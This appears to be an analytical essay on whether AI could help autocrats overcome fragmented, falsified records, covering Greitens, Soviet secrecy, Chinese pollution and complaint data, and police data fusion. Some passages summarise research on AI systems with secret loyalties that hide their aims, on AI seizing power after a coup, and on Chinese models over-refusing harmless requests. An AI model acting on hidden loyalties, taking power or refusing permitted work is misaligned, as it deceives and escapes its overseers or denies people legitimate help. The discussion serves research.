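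Greitens (2016), in *A theory of coercive institutions and state violence*, describes two ways in which divided services lead to more violence against citizens. Through the "intelligence pathway", they collect and share less information and analyse it less well, so they can't pick out a protest's organisers in advance and end up hurting many more people. Through the "incentives pathway", their agents have something to gain from violence, for example because rival services may compete to look zealous.

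Greitens's main evidence comes from three anti-communist dictatorships that were allied with the United States during the Cold War. In the Philippines, Ferdinand Marcos feared that a military coup would replace him with another elite family, according to *Dictators and their Secret Police* (2016). As he moved towards declaring martial law in 1972, he reorganised his security services to prevent a coup. Greitens lists five organisations that shared responsibility for internal security under him, with no authority coordinating them. He also favoured recruits with the right schooling, ethnicity and family ties, according to *Coercive institutions and repression in the Philippines*. Political arrests, disappearances and killings by the security forces then rose until he fell in 1986.

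Taiwan took the opposite approach, with a National Security Bureau coordinating the services from 1955. Greitens (2013), in *Coercive Institutions and State Violence under Authoritarianism*, writes that Chiang Kai-shek's forces killed thousands of people in the early years of his rule there but executed almost nobody in the regime's last two decades. In South Korea, Park Chung-hee kept four competing agencies, while his successor Chun Doo-hwan relied on one lead agency. State violence there rose and fell over time and varied by region, so the Korean case is less clear-cut than the other two.

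Greitens drew on rulers' diaries, security agencies' papers, American archives and more than 140 interviews. In the Weatherhead East Asian Institute's *WEAI Author Q&A*, she says that, paradoxically, the regimes that most fear their people end up using less violence against them, because they build security services that can watch the population closely.

But Taiwan's services may have been better informed partly because they had more than eight times as many employees per head of population as the Philippines' did. By her figures, Taiwan had one internal security employee for every 132 people, and the Philippines had one for every 1,120. If staffing explains part of the difference, joining the Philippine agencies' files would have helped Marcos less than the comparison suggests.

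### Rulers who prevented coups by other means

Some rulers have avoided coups without dividing their security services. In *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 26* (Feaver, Brooks and colleagues, 2019), a review of Greitens's book, Risa Brooks points to Egypt, where Hosni Mubarak avoided a coup for three decades by striking a bargain with the military. Some communist governments in Eastern Europe had centralised services and prevented coups through a professional army and close monitoring by the party. Brooks also sees a risk of circular reasoning. A ruler who has found another way to prevent coups will not seem to fear one, so he will fit Greitens's theory as someone who was free to unify his services.

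Another reviewer, Joseph Wright, objects that security services can see when a ruler is about to weaken them, and may act first. He adds that almost all of Greitens's cases became democracies peacefully, while most dictatorships since 1945 have survived, given way to another dictatorship or ended in violence.

The Eastern European example matters for AI because it suggests that rulers can watch their security services instead of dividing them. Thomson's *Watching the Watchers* compares six communist regimes after Stalin died in 1953. In East Germany and Romania, the leaders stayed in power, kept control of the secret police and expanded them. In Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland, the leaders soon lost office and the ruling groups lost control of the security apparatus. Those groups then limited what the secret police could do, even though this increased the risk of disorder.

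All six regimes had similar institutions and the same patron in Moscow. In Thomson's account, they differed in whether their leaders could control a powerful secret police. Leaders would probably also have to consider whether they could control a tool that searches every record in the state, and during a succession struggle they might prefer that nobody had one.

### Why China spreads its surveillance

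China's leaders have tried to watch the public closely without depending on any one agency. Minxin Pei calls this "distributed surveillance". He told The Diplomat that the state spreads the work across different bureaucracies and every level of government. State-owned companies, universities and neighbourhood committees all take part.

According to Pei, two Chinese ministries share domestic political spying. The police ministry's "political security protection" bureau and its local equivalents do most of it. The Ministry of State Security has a smaller role and concentrates on ethnic minorities and people it suspects of having foreign connections. Pei told the China Media Project that a centralised agency like the Stasi, the East German secret police, requires a large bureaucracy that could eventually threaten the ruling party.

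This may still fit Greitens's argument, even though China divides its services and is good at stopping protests early, because what she calls fragmentation includes the lack of any authority to coordinate the services. The Philippines under Marcos had no such authority, whereas the Chinese Communist Party has committees at each level that oversee the police, the courts and state security. China's services may therefore be dividing the work under a single authority, which is closer to Taiwan's arrangement than to the Philippines'. This also suggests that a ruler can coordinate what several services know without merging them, so the dilemma may be less strict than it sounds.

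### What secrecy cost Soviet rulers

The Soviet Union took the separation of records much further. In August 1948 its Finance Ministry was preparing the national budget, which included the upkeep of millions of labour camp prisoners and their guards. It asked the Interior Ministry, which ran the camps, to confirm their numbers. According to Harrison's *Secret Leviathan*, the Interior Ministry refused because too many employees of the Finance Ministry and two state banks would see the figures.

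In earlier years the Interior Ministry had lent the figures to the Finance Ministry, where two or three highly trusted workers processed and returned them. The Interior Ministry now proposed to supply only financial totals, as the armed forces and the state security ministry already did. Lavrentii Beria, Stalin's deputy, passed the proposal to two subordinates with a note telling them to resolve it.

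The Interior Ministry was following the leadership's own principle. A Politburo resolution of 1927 limited knowledge of secret matters to those for whom it was "absolutely necessary to be informed". From 1922, every state office and enterprise had a secret department staffed by party members and supervised by the secret police.

These rules created a lot of paperwork. Harrison (2017), in *Secrecy and State Capacity*, examined a catalogue of management files that the KGB, the Soviet security service, kept in Lithuania. About a third of the files from 1954 to 1982 existed to keep track of secret documents. The tracking records were secret too, so officials had to track those as well. Harrison (2015), in *Costing secrecy*, compares this with the three American departments responsible for most federal spending on secrecy. In 2010, their spending on protecting secrets equalled 3.1 per cent of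 the cost of the activities concerned. The comparison is rough because the KGB figure is based on files and the American figure on money. Harrison also warns that the KGB may have been more secretive than the rest of the Soviet state.

In 1947 Stalin introduced long prison sentences for revealing a secret by accident, and fear of them made secrecy even more disruptive. The location of every labour camp was a secret, so a camp commandant couldn't order food without revealing it and committing a crime. Officials wrote anxious letters to their superiors and set up working groups, which discussed solutions for years and adopted none. The camps kept running because everybody found ways around the law. The instructions for handling secret papers were top secret, so people cleared only for "secret" papers weren't allowed to read the rules they had to follow.

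The leaders ended up uninformed as well. In the late 1980s, Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to publish the true defence budget to win the trust of Western arms negotiators, but nobody knew what it was. Official weapons prices were unrelated to costs, and the subsidies that made up the difference were scattered through other budgets. An honest attempt to add up the spending produced a total too small to believe. In 1989 Gorbachev announced a budget of 77.3 billion roubles, which was still well below Western estimates.

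Some officials used secrecy rules that were supposed to protect the regime from outsiders to deceive the regime itself. In the 1930s, civilian ministries labelled their slush funds "secret" to keep auditors away. Managers of arms factories refused to show the defence ministry their production costs, although the law based prices on those costs.

Harrison thinks the rulers acted rationally in accepting a less capable state, because secrecy kept them in power. He notes that the regime collapsed soon after the secrecy did. He infers that they must have expected a benefit at least as large as the loss of capacity they accepted. That inference is weaker than the archival evidence, because it assumes that the rulers knew how much capacity they were losing. They didn't know how much they spent on tanks, so they are unlikely to have known how much they spent on tracking documents.

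### Central-only access

AI might give a ruler central-only access, in which the ruler's office can read every agency's records but the agencies can't read one another's. Each agency would keep its own commanders, staff and database. An AI agent in the ruler's office would have an account on every system, and only the ruler and a few aides would receive its answers.

In the 1948 dispute, such an agent could have read the Interior Ministry's head counts, worked out what the camps should cost and given the Finance Ministry a single sum in roubles. The Interior Ministry's own proposal would also have given the Finance Ministry a single sum, but nobody there could have checked it. Gorbachev's problem was harder, because the accounts recorded false prices. Even so, AI agents are suited to tedious work like searching thousands of ledgers for hidden subsidies.

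A ruler could have set up a central reading room without AI, but the many analysts it needed would have formed a large and very well-informed secret police. East Germany had one secret police officer for every 166 people. If AI agents can do most of the reading, the ruler may need to trust a few dozen people instead of several thousand.

The same agent could monitor the security services for the ruler. It might detect that a garrison near the capital had cancelled leave and drawn extra fuel in the same week. Party officials did this monitoring by hand in Eastern Europe. If AI did it better, a ruler might be able to merge his services and get the advantages of a unified apparatus with less fear of a coup.

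However, central-only access would remove only part of the dilemma that Greitens describes. It could help the centre analyse what the services already know, but it would do less about what they fail to collect, since few people will talk to agents from a narrow and unpopular group. It also would not change the services' incentives. Even if Marcos had had an excellent overview of his five services, they might still have tried to outdo one another.

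Agencies would also learn some of what is in each other's files when the ruler acted on them. If the ruler orders the police to arrest a general because of something in a military intelligence file, the police learn part of what is in the file. An order can leave out the reason, but officers who don't know the reason are more likely to make mistakes. Similarly, if Finance Ministry officials knew roughly what it cost to keep a prisoner, they could have divided the total by that amount to estimate the number of prisoners.

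### China's state security bureaus

China has already moved one of its security services towards something like central-only access by changing who appoints the officials. *The Power Vertical* (Schwarck, 2024) traces how the Ministry of State Security gained control of its local bureaus. When the ministry began work in 1983, local party committees chose the bureau chiefs and paid most of the bureaus' costs. Between 1997 and 2004, one city bureau in Guangxi spent an average of 40.4 million renminbi a year on administration and only 1.43 million on operations, the part the ministry had traditionally funded.

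The committees used their control to limit what Beijing knew. A bureau chief in Jiangxi complained in 1999 that they routinely suppressed bad news that could discredit local leaders. They also blocked requests to place undercover officers in other departments and interfered when bureaus looked into foreign investments. Some thought state security work would scare away foreign and Taiwanese businesspeople.

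In 2000 the central government put city bureaus under their provincial bureaus, and several provincial bureaus then closed or shrank the city ones. Hubei, for example, closed four and kept nine. In about 2016 and 2017 the central government put the provincial bureaus under the ministry. There is little direct evidence of this second change, so Schwarck infers it from speeches, local reports and legislation. He expects the bureaus to serve as the centre's "eyes and ears" in the provinces and to be freer to press their demands on other agencies.

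Beijing thus strengthened the vertical authority of central ministries (*tiao*) at the expense of the horizontal authority of local governments (*kuai*), so state security and the police now have less need to please provincial party bosses. The two services remain separate and can still check each other.

The reform suggests that Xi wants better information from the provinces badly enough to give up some local flexibility. But it has also strengthened the state security ministry, and Schwarck expects the state security system to remain a powerful interest group after Xi is gone.

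### The people who run the system

Whoever ran a central AI system would have much more information than the Ministry of State Security has. They could read the files that the police and the army keep on each other, and probably the files both keep on the ruler's colleagues. They could also decide what the ruler sees. If they joined a plot, one added instruction might stop the AI from reporting on the other plotters.

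The ruler would try to hire loyal people, but loyalty is hard to measure. In December 1972 the KGB in the Lithuanian city of Panevėžys listed 79 people who held senior posts despite compromising evidence in their files. Harrison counts 128 pieces of evidence against them. Only three concerned suspicious behaviour at the time, and most of the rest concerned things like family background or what they had done in the 1940s. An AI agent could assemble such a file in minutes, but a longer list of relatives abroad wouldn't show who was planning to betray the ruler.

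Another option is to trust the machine instead. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar observe that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. They warn that AI could remove this limit in three ways:

- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- Somebody could build AI systems with secret loyalties, which behave normally until they have a chance to act for their hidden master.
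- A few people could gain exclusive access to AI that is very good at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

The paper considers AI that surpasses top human experts, and its worst scenarios involve robot soldiers. An agent that only reads records would give its owner much less power. But the paper says the danger applies to autocracies as well as democracies. An agent loyal only to a sitting dictator would solve his problem of disloyal analysts, but one secretly loyal to its developer or to the head of his intelligence service would be worse than any human spy, because it would have access to every file and all its copies would share that loyalty. Researchers have already built demonstration models that hide their aims in this way.

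One participant in a discussion of the report *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who seizes power with AI has to trust the AI and can't easily use people to control it, so the coup might make it easier for the AI to take power for itself. A ruler with central-only access would face a milder version of this problem. To check the agent's answers, he needs people who can see the original records, but the more people he lets in, the further he moves from central-only access.

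The ruler would have good reason to check an AI agent's answers. Even the best agent that Ma and colleagues tested was often wrong when a question involved several databases. Newer agents may do much better, but a rare mistake could still lead the ruler to arrest a loyal general. The general's service could probably spot the error, but the ruler couldn't tell its denial from a cover-up.

Central access also creates a single point of failure. Under the Soviet arrangement, a foreign spy in the Finance Ministry could have stolen that ministry's papers, but would have had to copy them by hand or with a camera. A spy who gets hold of the central agent's account could use it to retrieve anything in any agency's files. Leaving the records where they are, instead of copying them into one database, wouldn't prevent this, because the account can reach all of them. Limits on each request would help,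 as would logs of every search if someone reads them.

Forethought advises democratic governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single developer can subvert all of them. A dictator could similarly have two teams run separate agents over the same records, with neither team able to see the other's work. If the agents gave different answers, he would know that something was wrong. This would extend coup-proofing from the security services to the AI systems. It would make a secret loyalty harder to exploit, but would also double the number of people who could read everything.

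The appeal of joined records depends on whether one person rules. A leader who already dominates his colleagues, as Xi seems to, would probably control the system himself and gain the most from it. In a collective leadership, each member has to worry about which colleague will control it. Kosygin turned against the Soviet computer network for much the same reason, and members of a divided Politburo today would have more to fear than he did, because an AI agent could read their files.

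## Would joined records tell the centre the truth?

Even with an account on every agency's system, a ruler could read only what officials had chosen to enter. Whether two records fit together doesn't show whether they are true. If the personnel office listed the woman in the example as contented only because its chief had promised contented workers, joining her records would not make the entry true.

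### Why rulers struggle to learn the truth

Rulers struggle to learn the truth from people who are afraid to tell it, which political scientists call the information problem. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called one version the dictator's dilemma. The more power a ruler has to punish people, the less willing they are to say what they think of him, so he can't tell how much support he has.

Ordinary citizens hide their resentment of the government by acting loyal in public, which another economist, Timur Kuran, calls preference falsification. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) point out in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that measures of compliance can then mislead rulers about how discontented people are. Hidden anger is dangerous for rulers because a small protest can set off a much larger one, as in East Germany before the Berlin Wall fell. Farrell (2023) writes in *Fully automated data driven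 authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that this is why some authoritarian governments quietly run opinion polls that only officials may read.

Officials have a further motive, because their careers depend on figures they supply themselves. In China, leaders at each level of government use a points system to decide who gets promoted one level down. *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen, 2018) describes internal documents in which economic development might count for 100 points out of 350 and social stability for 75. Some targets are "vetoes", so an official who fails to prevent protests or root out corruption can lose a promotion however well the economy does.

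The political scientist Jeremy Wallace and other researchers have studied how Chinese officials falsify economic figures. Pan and Chen cite research on the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign of forced industrialisation. The research found that provincial leaders with more to gain in their careers were more likely to falsify figures on agricultural procurement, and that this raised the death rate.

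### Complaints that never reached the province

Pan and Chen could see what one local government kept from its superiors. In December 2014 somebody leaked the emails of a party propaganda department in south central China. The department served a prefecture, the level of government between a province and a county. The researchers call it J. Prefecture. The department's jobs included collecting citizens' online complaints and reporting them to the province. The emails contained both the reports it sent to the province and the ones it kept for internal use.

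Between January and November 2014, the department recorded 1,412 complaints, leaving out exact duplicates. It was much less likely to pass on the ones that could hurt the prefecture's own leaders:

| Subject of the complaint | Recorded | Sent to the province | Share sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoing by the prefecture government | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Wrongdoing in counties where prefecture leaders were born or had worked | 187 | 71 | 38% |
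| Wrongdoing in other counties | 136 | 68 | 50% |
| All complaints | 1,412 | 590 | 42% |

The department passed on an accusation that a police chief in one county had led the torture of suspects, who went without water for about 30 hours. It did not pass on a complaint from another county that city management officers had beaten citizens outside a building where officials were holding a provincial conference on petitions and social stability.

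The pattern held when Pan and Chen allowed for other explanations, such as how common a complaint was or whether it fell under the province's jurisdiction. Complaints affecting a group were also much less likely to be reported upward than those affecting one person or household, although a province worried about protests would presumably care more about group complaints.

The propaganda chief had good reason to protect the prefecture's leaders, because they controlled the chief's promotion and the provincial propaganda department did not. The chief's department sent the province real complaints but left others out, which is harder to punish than inventing a statistic. An AI agent that checked every report the province received might have found nothing false in any of them.

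The emails come from only one prefecture and don't show what officials told the province by phone. Pan and Chen looked at the careers of leaders in 54 other prefectures and estimated that between 20 and 83 per cent of China's prefectures had similar incentives. That range is too wide to show how typical J. Prefecture was.

But AI could have helped the province a lot, because people had posted 84 per cent of the complaints publicly, on websites that the prefecture had no power to censor. Pan and Chen infer that the province wasn't spending the time or money to read them. They cite an estimate that it would take 2,080 hours of work, about a year for one person, to find the strikes mentioned in three years of posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network. An AI agent could do that reading at a small fraction of the cost and compare the posts with the prefecture's reports.

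An agent with access to the department's own files would have had an even easier task, because the department had listed the complaints it was holding back. Pan and Chen found the omissions in much this way, using the leaked emails. In this case, the province would have learned from the joined records about complaints that its subordinates wanted to hide.

Joined records might not keep the province informed for long. Once officials knew that the province could read their internal lists, they could stop making them, or discuss awkward complaints only in person. Provincial leaders also have to want the information. Pan and Chen suggest that superiors who can't monitor their subordinates well may prefer to plead ignorance if a scandal breaks, or may join in the corruption themselves.

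### What happened when machines reported the pollution

China took local officials out of its air pollution reporting. Local environmental bureaus used to collect the readings and submit them to the central authorities, which did not validate them. A bureau could leave out the most polluted hours or write down a lower number. In 2012 the government began connecting monitoring stations to a system that sent their readings to the central government in real time.

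Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after each city changed its reporting system. They concentrated on PM10, airborne particles no more than 10 micrometres across. There was no reason for actual pollution to jump on the day of the change, so a sudden jump in the readings would suggest that the earlier ones were false.

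Reported PM10 rose immediately by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, which is 35 per cent of the average reading after the switch, and stayed higher. The PM10 instruments had not changed. Neither satellite measurements of haze nor the air monitors at American consulates showed a jump. Cities could switch before their official deadline, so some might have picked a convenient moment, but the jump was even larger in cities that waited for the deadline.

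Greenstone and colleagues also estimated the jump separately for 74 cities. It was positive and statistically significant in 33, and above 75 micrograms in 12. Poorer cities and more polluted ones tended to underreport more. Officials seem to have falsified mainly PM10, the figure that mattered for their careers. It determined the official pollution index more than 90 per cent of the time. Readings for nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 per cent, and those for sulphur dioxide did not change significantly.

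If the central government had instead used an AI agent to reconcile the old reports from all 123 cities, it would have got a consistent national database that greatly understated air pollution. Automatic sensing worked because it bypassed the officials who were altering the numbers, and it didn't require a language model. The government bought equipment, at an expected cost of more than 2 billion renminbi, and took control of the readings away from the local bureaus.

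Officials can still tamper with the sensors. Chinese media have reported people spraying water in front of monitors, though Greenstone and colleagues think such tampering may have been less common than selective reporting. The new system raises an alert when nearby stations give different readings, so anyone who sprays one monitor may have to spray those around it too. An AI agent could make tampering harder still by comparing the readings with satellite and weather data.

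A bigger limitation is that sensors can measure only some of what a ruler wants to know. A camera might confirm that the woman in the example turned up for work, but it can't measure how she feels about her job. Sensors also couldn't have detected most of the embezzlement that people in J. Prefecture complained about.

### When cross-checking works

Where there is no sensor, an AI agent can still look for contradictions between records. Suppose making a tonne of cement takes about 100 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and a county reports that its cement works produced a million tonnes last year. The works should have used 100 million kilowatt-hours, but the grid company's meter shows 60 million. The agent can't tell whether either figure is wrong, since the works might have its own generator. But it can ask the county to explain the gap, and the county had no way to alter the grid company's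 meter.

Suppose the county's labour office claims that 95 per cent of laid-off workers have found new jobs, when the true figure is 60 per cent. The social insurance bureau, the planning commission and the statistics bureau each copy the claim into their own databases. An agent that joined all four sets of records would find that they agree, so the comparison would not reveal that the figure is false.

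If the four offices had counted independently, each with a one in ten chance of being wrong, all four would be wrong only once in 10,000 cases (0.1⁴). But three of them copied the first, so the chance that all four are wrong is one in ten. More copies make the figure look better supported without making it more likely to be true.

An agent could sometimes detect the copying, for example when figures match to the last decimal place or repeat the same typing error. It would have more trouble with offices that keep separate records but answer to the same boss. In J. Prefecture, the police would have known about protests and the petitions office about petitions, so both were possible sources for the province. But both, like the propaganda department, answered mainly to the prefecture's leaders.

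The tax, customs and state security services answer to their own superiors, so their records are better for checking a local government's claims. This gives the central government a reason to keep some fragmentation, because a cross-check needs two sources that the same person doesn't control. China's 2025 data-sharing regulations ban repeat collection, which could make cross-checking harder by removing a second count that might have exposed a false one.

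To correct old records, Greenstone and colleagues trained a neural network, a type of AI, on the readings from after the switch, so that it learned how PM10 relates to satellite measurements and the weather. Its estimates of the true levels before the switch were, on average, 29 per cent higher than the figures cities had reported. The method needed satellites that local officials couldn't influence and a period of accurate readings to learn from, and a ruler who wants to correct 20 years of reports on public opinion has no equivalent of either.

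### Does AI inform autocrats or mislead them?

The historian Yuval Harari argued in 2018 that AI could turn one of authoritarianism's main weaknesses, its urge to centralise information, into a decisive advantage. China's leaders seem to hope for something similar. *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber 2025) describes their wish to see events without relying on reports from bureaucrats with their own agendas. The pollution monitors are good evidence that this can work for things a machine can measure.

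Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argued in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI can instead make dictators' decisions worse. In Farrell's later summary, data that affect officials' careers are already distorted, and AI trained on them will reproduce the distortions and may worsen them over time. Suppose police software has learned from old reports that a district is calm. It sends fewer officers there, they record fewer incidents, and the district looks calmer still. In a democracy, journalists or an opposition party might expose the error, but fewer people in an autocracy are free to do so. Farrell described the essay's claims as plausible arguments, not tested findings.

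In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang tested a closely related idea. When people censor themselves, the data contain fewer examples of dissent, so AI trained on the data gets worse at recognising it. Yang used a dataset of 10 million Weibo posts, according to Farrell, and a model that a Chinese social media company had built to score posts for political sensitivity. The AI's accuracy at censorship fell as repression increased, especially during political crises, when the government would need it most.

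Adding more censored posts hardly improved accuracy, but adding uncensored Chinese-language Twitter posts about similar subjects improved it significantly. An authoritarian government may therefore be able to use posts from freer countries as examples of what its own citizens are afraid to write. But the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that this is only a partial remedy, because people on Chinese platforms use coded language that may not resemble the language on Twitter.

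Yang's finding also applies less directly to an agent that reads government files. A censorship model has to learn from examples what dissent looks like, whereas today's language models have learned to read Chinese from a huge range of text. An agent doesn't need examples of dissent to notice that a factory's tax return contradicts its electricity bill. It would face Yang's problem if it had to judge from people's posts how angry a city was.

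Some critics doubt that autocrats need to know so much. One reader of Farrell's essay replied that the Chinese regime has survived since 1949 without especially good data on what its people think. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* points out that some surveillance works as intended, and that tools such as facial recognition have made it much harder for dissidents to organise anonymously. A government can follow a known critic without understanding public opinion, but it needs better information to anticipate a new protest movement or discover that a policy is failing.

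Anastasopoulos and Lian make a similar distinction. They accept that AI is useful for identifying people the state already suspects, but think it is much less reliable for finding unknown threats among millions of ordinary citizens. In one of their examples, a system that is 99 per cent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It would catch nearly all ten, but it would also flag about 10,000 innocent people (1 per cent of 999,990), so only about one in 1,000 of those flagged would be a threat.

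They conclude that better AI can't remove this problem. That may be too strong, because joined records could provide a second test. If that test were also 99 per cent accurate and its errors were independent of the first test's, only about 100 innocent people would fail both, and roughly one in 11 of the people flagged by both would be a real threat. But the errors may well not be independent. If the police and the neighbourhood committee both suspect a man because of the same informer, checking one file against the other will make him look guiltier without adding any evidence.

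Anastasopoulos and Lian also expect officials to adapt their data to what the leadership wants, hiding incidents when it demands stability and exaggerating threats when it demands vigilance. AI can make the results look like hard data, so leaders may trust them more than the same claims from a provincial governor.

A ruler's aides may add to the problem. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a mathematical model in which repression gives a dictator more to lose if he falls from power. He therefore values loyalty over competence in his subordinates, which makes serious mistakes more likely. An AI agent could give such a ruler information that his aides lack the skill to find, but they could still keep bad news from him.

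### Political control inside the models

Even if the records are accurate, the model that reads them may not report them fully. A Chinese government office would probably use a Chinese model, and Chinese law requires AI services to restrict content that threatens state power or social stability. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused more often, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* reports refusal rates of 30 to 60 per cent for Chinese models and 0 to 3 per cent for Western ones.

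*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models to find out what triggers the refusals. The models received the same requests set in China, a foreign country or a fictional place. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. They were also more likely to refuse requests that would help people act together, even when the action was peaceful and supported the government.

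This largely matches the priorities of China's human censors, who have often left criticism online while removing posts that could help people organise. The state benefits from tolerating some criticism, which reveals grievances and corrupt officials. But the Chinese models also refused some mild criticism that posed little risk of protest, even though they could distinguish criticism from organising. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers are cautious because they risk punishment for allowing too much, whereas the loss of useful information harms the state as a whole.

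An office that used such a model to summarise complaints from J. Prefecture might therefore miss some of the complaints the propaganda department held back. The experiments didn't test this, and a model may be less likely to refuse to summarise a file than to write criticism. The government could also order a version with fewer restrictions for its own use. That may not be difficult, since Liu and colleagues found that the models that refused most were not the ones whose restrictions were hardest to bypass.

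A favourable slant could be harder to remove than refusals, because no message shows users that it is there. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that commercial models answered the same questions about China's institutions and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English. They link this to state-controlled media in the models' training text. If the slant also affects how models summarise documents, an official who asks in Chinese how a province is doing could get a rosier answer than the province's files support.

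## What have Chinese agencies achieved with AI so far?

A model that writes overly positive summaries misleads only the officials who rely on it, and outsiders can't easily tell how many Chinese officials do. News reports tend to describe the same achievement whether a city has announced an AI system, bought one, put one into use or measured whether it helped. Most of the evidence concerns announcements and purchases. The evidence on the police goes back furthest, because they began combining records well before language models could read them.

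### Police data fusion

In 2017 China's retiring security chief, Meng Jianzhu, briefed members of the party's top leadership on using AI to predict threats to social order. Schwarck's *Behind the Golden Shield* (2017) describes this use of AI as the latest stage of a nationwide police network that attempts to connect surveillance equipment with personal information in public records. A "smart policing" campaign that began the same year pressed the "notoriously fragmented" provincial police bureaus to consolidate their data and set up continuous flows of new data, according to netaskari's *Smart Policing with Chinese Characters*.

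CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this merging of datasets "data fusion". One example is the Police Cloud, which the police ministry has run since 2015 through computing centres in the provinces. Its sources include identity cards, camera footage, medical histories, supermarket memberships, deliveries, hotel stays and petitions to the government, according to CSET, which cites Human Rights Watch. The system is meant to reveal connections between people that an officer would struggle to spot.

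The Sharp Eyes camera programme collects faces and number plates, and the authorities also want phone numbers, WeChat accounts and the hardware addresses that identify individual devices. They add map coordinates and send everything to a "societal resource integration platform", which matches the faces and vehicles against public and private video. CSET found such platforms in Xinjiang and at least four other provinces.

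AI does join records here, though the AI is image recognition and not a language model. Video from a hotel lobby can't be matched to anyone's records until someone identifies the people in it. Face-recognition software can attach an identity to each face, in effect using the face as the shared field that links the footage to other records. The police can then search the footage alongside the hotel's guest register.

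CSET also reports that these systems suffer from incomplete data, incompatible software and human inefficiency. Scholars have found that the bodies responsible for integrating data across departments lack information that stays inside the vertical hierarchies, and city officials described the same pattern to the Wuhan researchers. In Linyi, where Sharp Eyes began as a pilot, the government upgraded residents' cable boxes so that they could watch camera feeds on television and report crimes with a button on the remote control. CSET traces the idea of citizens watching one another to the Cultural Revolution and considers it a deliberate part of the design, so the use of residents doesn't prove that the software was weak.

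The gaps probably matter less for people the police already watch. Chinese authorities classify some people as "focus personnel", including petitioners, people they link to terrorism and people they accuse of undermining stability. If the list is short enough, officers can fill the gaps by hand.

### Cities and their neighbours

In an essay published in October 2025, Weber writes that China has concentrated on integrating data for the past fifteen years. But cities and provinces bought their technology from different firms, so their systems don't always work together, and police software is often incompatible with that of other services in the same city.

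Integration then spread from cities to groups of neighbouring provinces. Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei, with about 109 million people, were the first to work on sharing data across provincial borders. Jiangsu, Shanghai and Zhejiang, with 174 million people, followed. Weber concludes that the party can monitor more than 20 per cent of China's population through "a single pair of screens".

The percentage is right if it means the share of Chinese people who live in the two regions (283 million out of 1.4 billion), but it doesn't measure how much of the provinces' information about them appears on the screens. Weber doesn't specify which records the provinces share, and he cites no source for the arrangements. The type of record matters because provinces once "shared" health codes by exchanging a colour without the test results behind it. Weber also says that information from Tibet still has to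 pass through layers of officials before it reaches Beijing.

Within cities, the best-known systems are "city brains", which bring data from many municipal services into one command centre. Hangzhou's could track cars a decade ago and can now follow pedestrians, cyclists and goods passing through airports and railway stations. According to Weber, the city has also introduced City Brain GPT, which offers residents "digitized 'civil servants'" to answer their questions. Weber's source is a March 2025 newspaper article about the start of construction on a new version of the city brain, so the chatbot may be unfinished. Explaining how to apply for a permit also requires access to the rules more than to residents' records.

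City brains are nevertheless spreading. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) notes that Hong Kong announced plans for an AI-powered one in September 2026.

### Lenovo's agents in Yichang and Wuyishan

The computer company Lenovo makes the system that most resembles an AI agent reading eight agencies' databases. In March 2025 Lenovo introduced the Urban Super Intelligent System, an upgrade of the city brain, and chose Yichang and Wuyishan as the first two cities to use it. Yichang's plentiful hydropower makes computing cheap there, and Wuyishan is a tourist centre.

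Weber describes a design in which one "superagent" coordinates several other agents. For instance, a transport agent and a commercial agent exchange information about traffic, passenger numbers, sales and consumer preferences. Earlier city brains recommended decisions, whereas this one can also carry them out. People still set its goals and approve crucial decisions.

Weber then imagines what such a system could do after a protest. A police officer tells the superagent to make sure it doesn't happen again. The agents identify everyone who took part, bar them from public transport for two days and keep their cars within set limits. Another agent messages their friends and relatives, warning them to stay away. The protesters have to do community service and spend an hour a day talking to an AI that mixes interrogation with indoctrination.

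He labels this scenario hypothetical, and nothing like it has been reported from either city in his essay. His evidence for the real system is Chinese articles from its launch week, with headlines such as "Another Success!" Although these are good evidence that Lenovo launched a product, they only weakly support the claim that its agents exchange data reliably. Even if the agents do, both cities are easy tests of whether AI can overcome fragmentation, because each has a mayor who can order all the departments involved to take part.

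### Why RAND calls AI a workaround

The most recent study of AI in Chinese internal security supports a more limited reading of these projects. *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (Rinaldi and Mei, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, examines how Chinese security officials and institutions understand "intelligentization", the party's term for bringing AI into internal security work. It also covers what problems they want intelligentization to solve and what might follow.

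The paper's main finding is that Xi has centralised political authority over internal security "without unifying the fragmented bureaucracy that implements it". It describes AI as "a workaround, not a restructuring", with platforms designed to let the centre see more.

The central government restructured the state security bureaus when it took them away from local party committees. A platform, by contrast, doesn't change who controls an agency. If a city pays its police and decides who gets promoted, the police still have reason to please the city, even when Beijing can see the same information as the mayor.

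A workaround can still be very useful, as central-only access would be, but it depends on the organisations it bypasses to keep complete, up-to-date records.

Rinaldi and Mei's judgement covers what the platforms are for but not how well they work. They also warn that the push, which is meant to remove vulnerabilities, may create new ones. Weber names several possible vulnerabilities: police officers may rely on AI too much, senior officials may end up entrusting public security to systems they don't fully understand, and an AI system might carry out its instructions in ways its operators didn't want. He also expects citizens to become less forgiving, because a national system in Beijing would imply that the leadership knows about local abuses.

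Weber and the RAND researchers seem to differ about what happens to local officials. Weber expects officials to lose the ability to play down riots and exaggerate successes, because camera footage isn't shaped by a desire for promotion. That is plausible for a riot in a city square, but less so for the kind of embezzlement that people in J. Prefecture complained about.

### Language models in government offices

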